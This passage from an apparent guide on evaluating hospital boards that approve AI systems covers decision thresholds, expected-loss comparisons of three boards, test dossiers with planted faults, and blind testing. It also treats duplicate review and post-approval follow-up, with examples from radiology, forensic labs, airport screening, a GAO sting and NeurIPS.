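If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, *H* = 9*B* and the threshold is 10%. Unlike the members' blame, *H* and *B* cover losses to everyone affected, including patients.

Doctors have a version of this rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that the rule fails if the same outcome enters both the probability and the losses. A board could easily make that mistake. Suppose a faulty assistant has a 20% chance of causing harm worth £1 million. Then *H* is £200,000, which already includes the 20% chance, so members shouldn't also lower *p* because harm is unlikely.

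Some members will not want to put a number on how bad a death is. They can instead ask themselves how likely a serious fault would have to be before they refused approval, and work out the number from that. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a board member who would refuse approval at a 1% risk of a serious fault is treating a wrong approval as 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If another member's threshold is 20%, the two disagree about values, and more tests of the assistant won't settle that.

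The threshold should also vary with the proposal. US drug trials usually accept a 2.5% chance of a false positive, which can lead to the approval of a drug that doesn't work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed wrong approvals against wrong refusals using data on the burden of each disease. They calculated a best rate of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which they treated as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These are error rates for a trial, not probabilities that a particular drug is bad. But a board has the same reason to accept more risk where patients have no good alternative.

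### Three boards and twenty test dossiers

Suppose three boards each judge the same 20 dossiers, ten with a planted fault that should disqualify the system and ten that are sound. The last column assumes that 10% of real proposals are unsound and that *H* = 9*B*.

| | Faulty dossiers refused | Sound dossiers refused | Catch rate minus wrong-refusal rate | Expected loss per real proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
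| Board A | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.81*B* |
| Board B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.81*B* |
| Board C | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.36*B* |

Boards A and B are equally bad at telling faulty dossiers from sound ones, though A looks more lenient because it approves 17 of the dossiers and B approves 3. In the fourth column, which measures this ability, a perfect board would score 1 and a board that gave every applicant the same answer would score 0.

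Board A's expected loss comes from the 80% of unsound proposals it lets through and the 10% of sound ones it refuses:

0.1 × 0.8 × 9*B* + 0.9 × 0.1 × *B* = 0.72*B* + 0.09*B* = 0.81*B*.

For Board B, the two terms swap places. A board that approved every proposal unread, or refused every proposal, would lose 0.9*B* per proposal, so the reviews by Boards A and B achieve very little.

If better expertise turned Board A into Board C, it would save 0.45*B* per proposal, which is the most the board should pay for it. If a wrong refusal costs £5,000 on average, the saving is £2,250 per proposal, or £90,000 a year for the invented hospital's forty proposals. An evaluation engineer's £90,000 salary would use up the whole saving, even before pension contributions, but three similar hospitals that shared her would each save far more than they paid. The most a board should pay rises in proportion to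 *B*.

Boards A and B have equal losses only because of the assumptions. If 2% of proposals were unsound, A would lose about 0.24*B* per proposal, B 0.80*B* and C 0.23*B*, while approving everything would lose only 0.18*B*. A proposal that Board C refused would then have a 7.5% chance of a real fault, which is below the 10% threshold. Board C should therefore treat its first doubts as a reason to check again rather than a reason to refuse. A board can roughly estimate its own share of unsound proposals by paying an outside reviewer to examine a random sample of past ones closely.

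Twenty dossiers is also a small sample. Board C caught 8 of 10 faulty dossiers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 94% for its true catch rate. Board A caught 2 of 10, which gives an interval of about 6% to 51%. These results are fairly good evidence that C catches more than A, but a test this size couldn't reliably distinguish C from a board that caught six. Measuring a catch rate near 80% to within 10 points would take about 60 faulty dossiers.

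### Writing and sharing test dossiers

The easiest starting point is an old dossier for a system that another hospital has run for two years without trouble. The writer removes identifying details, makes two copies and plants one fault in one of them. The fault should be serious enough that a competent board that noticed it would refuse to approve the system, whatever else the dossier contained. For a triage assistant, the fault might be that the vendor dropped 130 visits after seeing the scores, most of them by the most urgent patients, which the board could discover from the dated logs.

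As with the hiring test, specialists who did not help write the dossier should try it first, one with the faulty copy and one with the sound copy. No board should receive both.

Boards can do more than approve or refuse, so the writer also has to decide in advance how to score their decisions. A deferral that asks about the missing visits should count as a catch, and so should a condition that would remove the fault before anyone used the system. Deferring a sound dossier is a wrong refusal, though the board could give it half weight if a delay does less harm than a final refusal. The markers should also record the board's reasons. If Board B named the planted fault in only two of its nine correct refusals, the other seven are not evidence of skill.

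The hospital allows 30 hours for a medium-risk proposal, so twenty full-length test dossiers would take 600 hours, nearly as much as its reviews for the whole year. Twenty shortened dossiers, at 4 hours each, would take 80 hours. Ten hospitals could share the writing. Each would write one faulty and one sound dossier and judge the other eighteen. A university could hold the answers and collect the results. If all nine boards that judged a faulty dossier missed the fault, their members would need training on it, or the dossier would need rewriting. The hospitals should replace the dossiers every year, since members change jobs and talk to each other.

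### Planting cases among real ones

Members who know that half the dossiers are faulty will probably look harder than usual. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured this effect in breast cancer screening in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a test session, they missed 12%.

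The sessions also differed in that the radiologists knew the second one was an experiment. The gap may be smaller for review boards, because their members read documents instead of searching images. But a board probably looks better than it is when it knows it is being tested and ten of the twenty dossiers are faulty. Planting a few faulty dossiers among its ordinary cases would measure its performance more accurately.

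A forensic laboratory in Houston has done this on a large scale. Its quality staff submitted 973 made-up cases between September 2015 and December 2018, with known drugs, blood samples, fingerprints and so on (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. The laboratory counted all 901 as satisfactory. In one drugs case, staff overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, but the case passed because the drug result was right. A board that scored only the final vote could miss similar errors.

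Analysts could recognise tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat to be a police officer's, several cases had consecutive numbers, and one examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charged them $1 for a wrong guess, then used the reasons they gave to improve later test cases. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

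Airports test baggage screeners with software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. But based on 51 screeners' ratings of 600 of the projected images, about 34% of such images look artificial or show an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Some of the hits may therefore show only that screeners can recognise a fake image.

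Planting cases may not improve judgement by itself. In laboratory experiments, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found that planting tumours changed how readily people reported a tumour. They found no convincing evidence that it made people better at telling tumours from healthy tissue than the usual system of two readers did.

The closest precedent for testing a review board is an undercover test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a surgical device and sent a vague, high-risk study of it to three commercial research ethics boards. One board judged the study "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously without checking the false claim that regulators had already cleared the device. A search of a public database would have exposed the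 claim. The other two boards asked questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer, and a member of one called the study the riskiest thing they had seen there. The investigators had picked boards that required little paperwork, so one failure in three is not an estimate of the failure rate for ethics boards in general.

Coast IRB, the board that approved the study, was overseeing about 300 active studies at the time, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter*. Its representative Daniel Dueber called the test an "elaborate scheme", and the GAO had forged a medical licence, according to Applied Clinical Trials. A hospital can avoid this kind of dispute by having its committee agree at the start of the year that some dossiers will be tests, without telling the committee which ones or when.

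The secretariat then needs a believable applicant. Members will look up an invented vendor, so using a real one, with its permission, is better. In Houston, several police officers let the quality staff submit requests in their names, and a head of department could do the same at the hospital. Somebody also has to answer the committee's questions convincingly, which is hard to do for a whole meeting. Planted dossiers are therefore most practical for the written stage of a review, and open tests for the full committee. The secretariat should reveal each planted dossier before anyone acts on the decision, and ask members whether they had guessed it was a test.

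Houston aimed for planted cases equal to 5% of its normal workload. A committee that reviews forty proposals a year would get two planted cases a year at that rate and need ten years to reach twenty. Ten hospitals with committees that size could reach twenty in one year by pooling their results, but the results would describe the average board rather than each hospital's own.

### Sending the same case to two boards

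Boards can also test their consistency on real proposals, even when nobody knows the right answer. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has done this twice with submitted papers. In 2014, its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021. The committees did not know about the experiment, and the organisers gave the copies the identification numbers of withdrawn papers so that nobody could spot them.

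The two committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They were even less consistent about ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

A disagreement rate has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If two boards each approve a share *a* of proposals at random, they will disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them. At the conference that would have been 35%, so its committees did better than chance, but not by much. Two hospital boards that each approve 90% of proposals would disagree on only 18% by chance. If they actually disagree on 15%, their 85% agreement rate is only slightly better than the 82% expected by chance.

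Some disagreement is harmless because the case is close. In 48% of the responses to a follow-up survey, NeurIPS committee chairs said the paper was borderline. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision was right, especially if both boards rely on the same engineer. Hospitals that are already considering the same product can still compare their reviews with little extra work, provided neither committee sees the other's decision first.

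### Following up real decisions

A board should also track what happens after its decisions. It can count how many of its conditions the applicant met, with evidence, by the agreed date. A high share means little if the conditions were easy, so someone should note whether any of them led to a change in the system.

Incidents after approval matter more, but they are too rare to judge a small board by. Suppose an unsound system has a 30% chance of causing an incident that staff notice within a year. Board A, with forty proposals, would approve about three unsound systems a year. It would still have about a 38% chance (0.976⁴⁰) of no incidents from that year's approvals, compared with about 79% for Board C. After each incident, the committee should check whether the dossier contained a warning. If it did, the members or their reviewer missed it. Otherwise, the committee may need to ask for different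 evidence next time.

When a board reverses a refusal, it should record why. If the vendor won approval by fixing a fault, the refusal was useful. A reversal on the same evidence suggests that either the refusal or the later approval was wrong.

Most wrong refusals are never discovered, because nobody sees what a refused system would have done. A board that learns only from the mistakes it can see may therefore become steadily more cautious.

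The committee can recover some of the missing information about systems it refused. Another hospital may have approved the same version and be willing to share its results. The committee can also let a refused system run silently, as it did during the trial of the triage assistant, and compare what the system proposed with what happened to the patients. For low-risk systems close to the approval threshold, it could choose at random between refusal and a short supervised trial, which would show how a fair sample of them turns out.

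Later success elsewhere is weaker evidence that a refusal was wrong. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 eventually appeared in other good venues, but their authors may have improved them first. A refused assistant that does well at another hospital two years later may likewise be a different version, so the committee should compare version numbers before it counts the refusal as a mistake.
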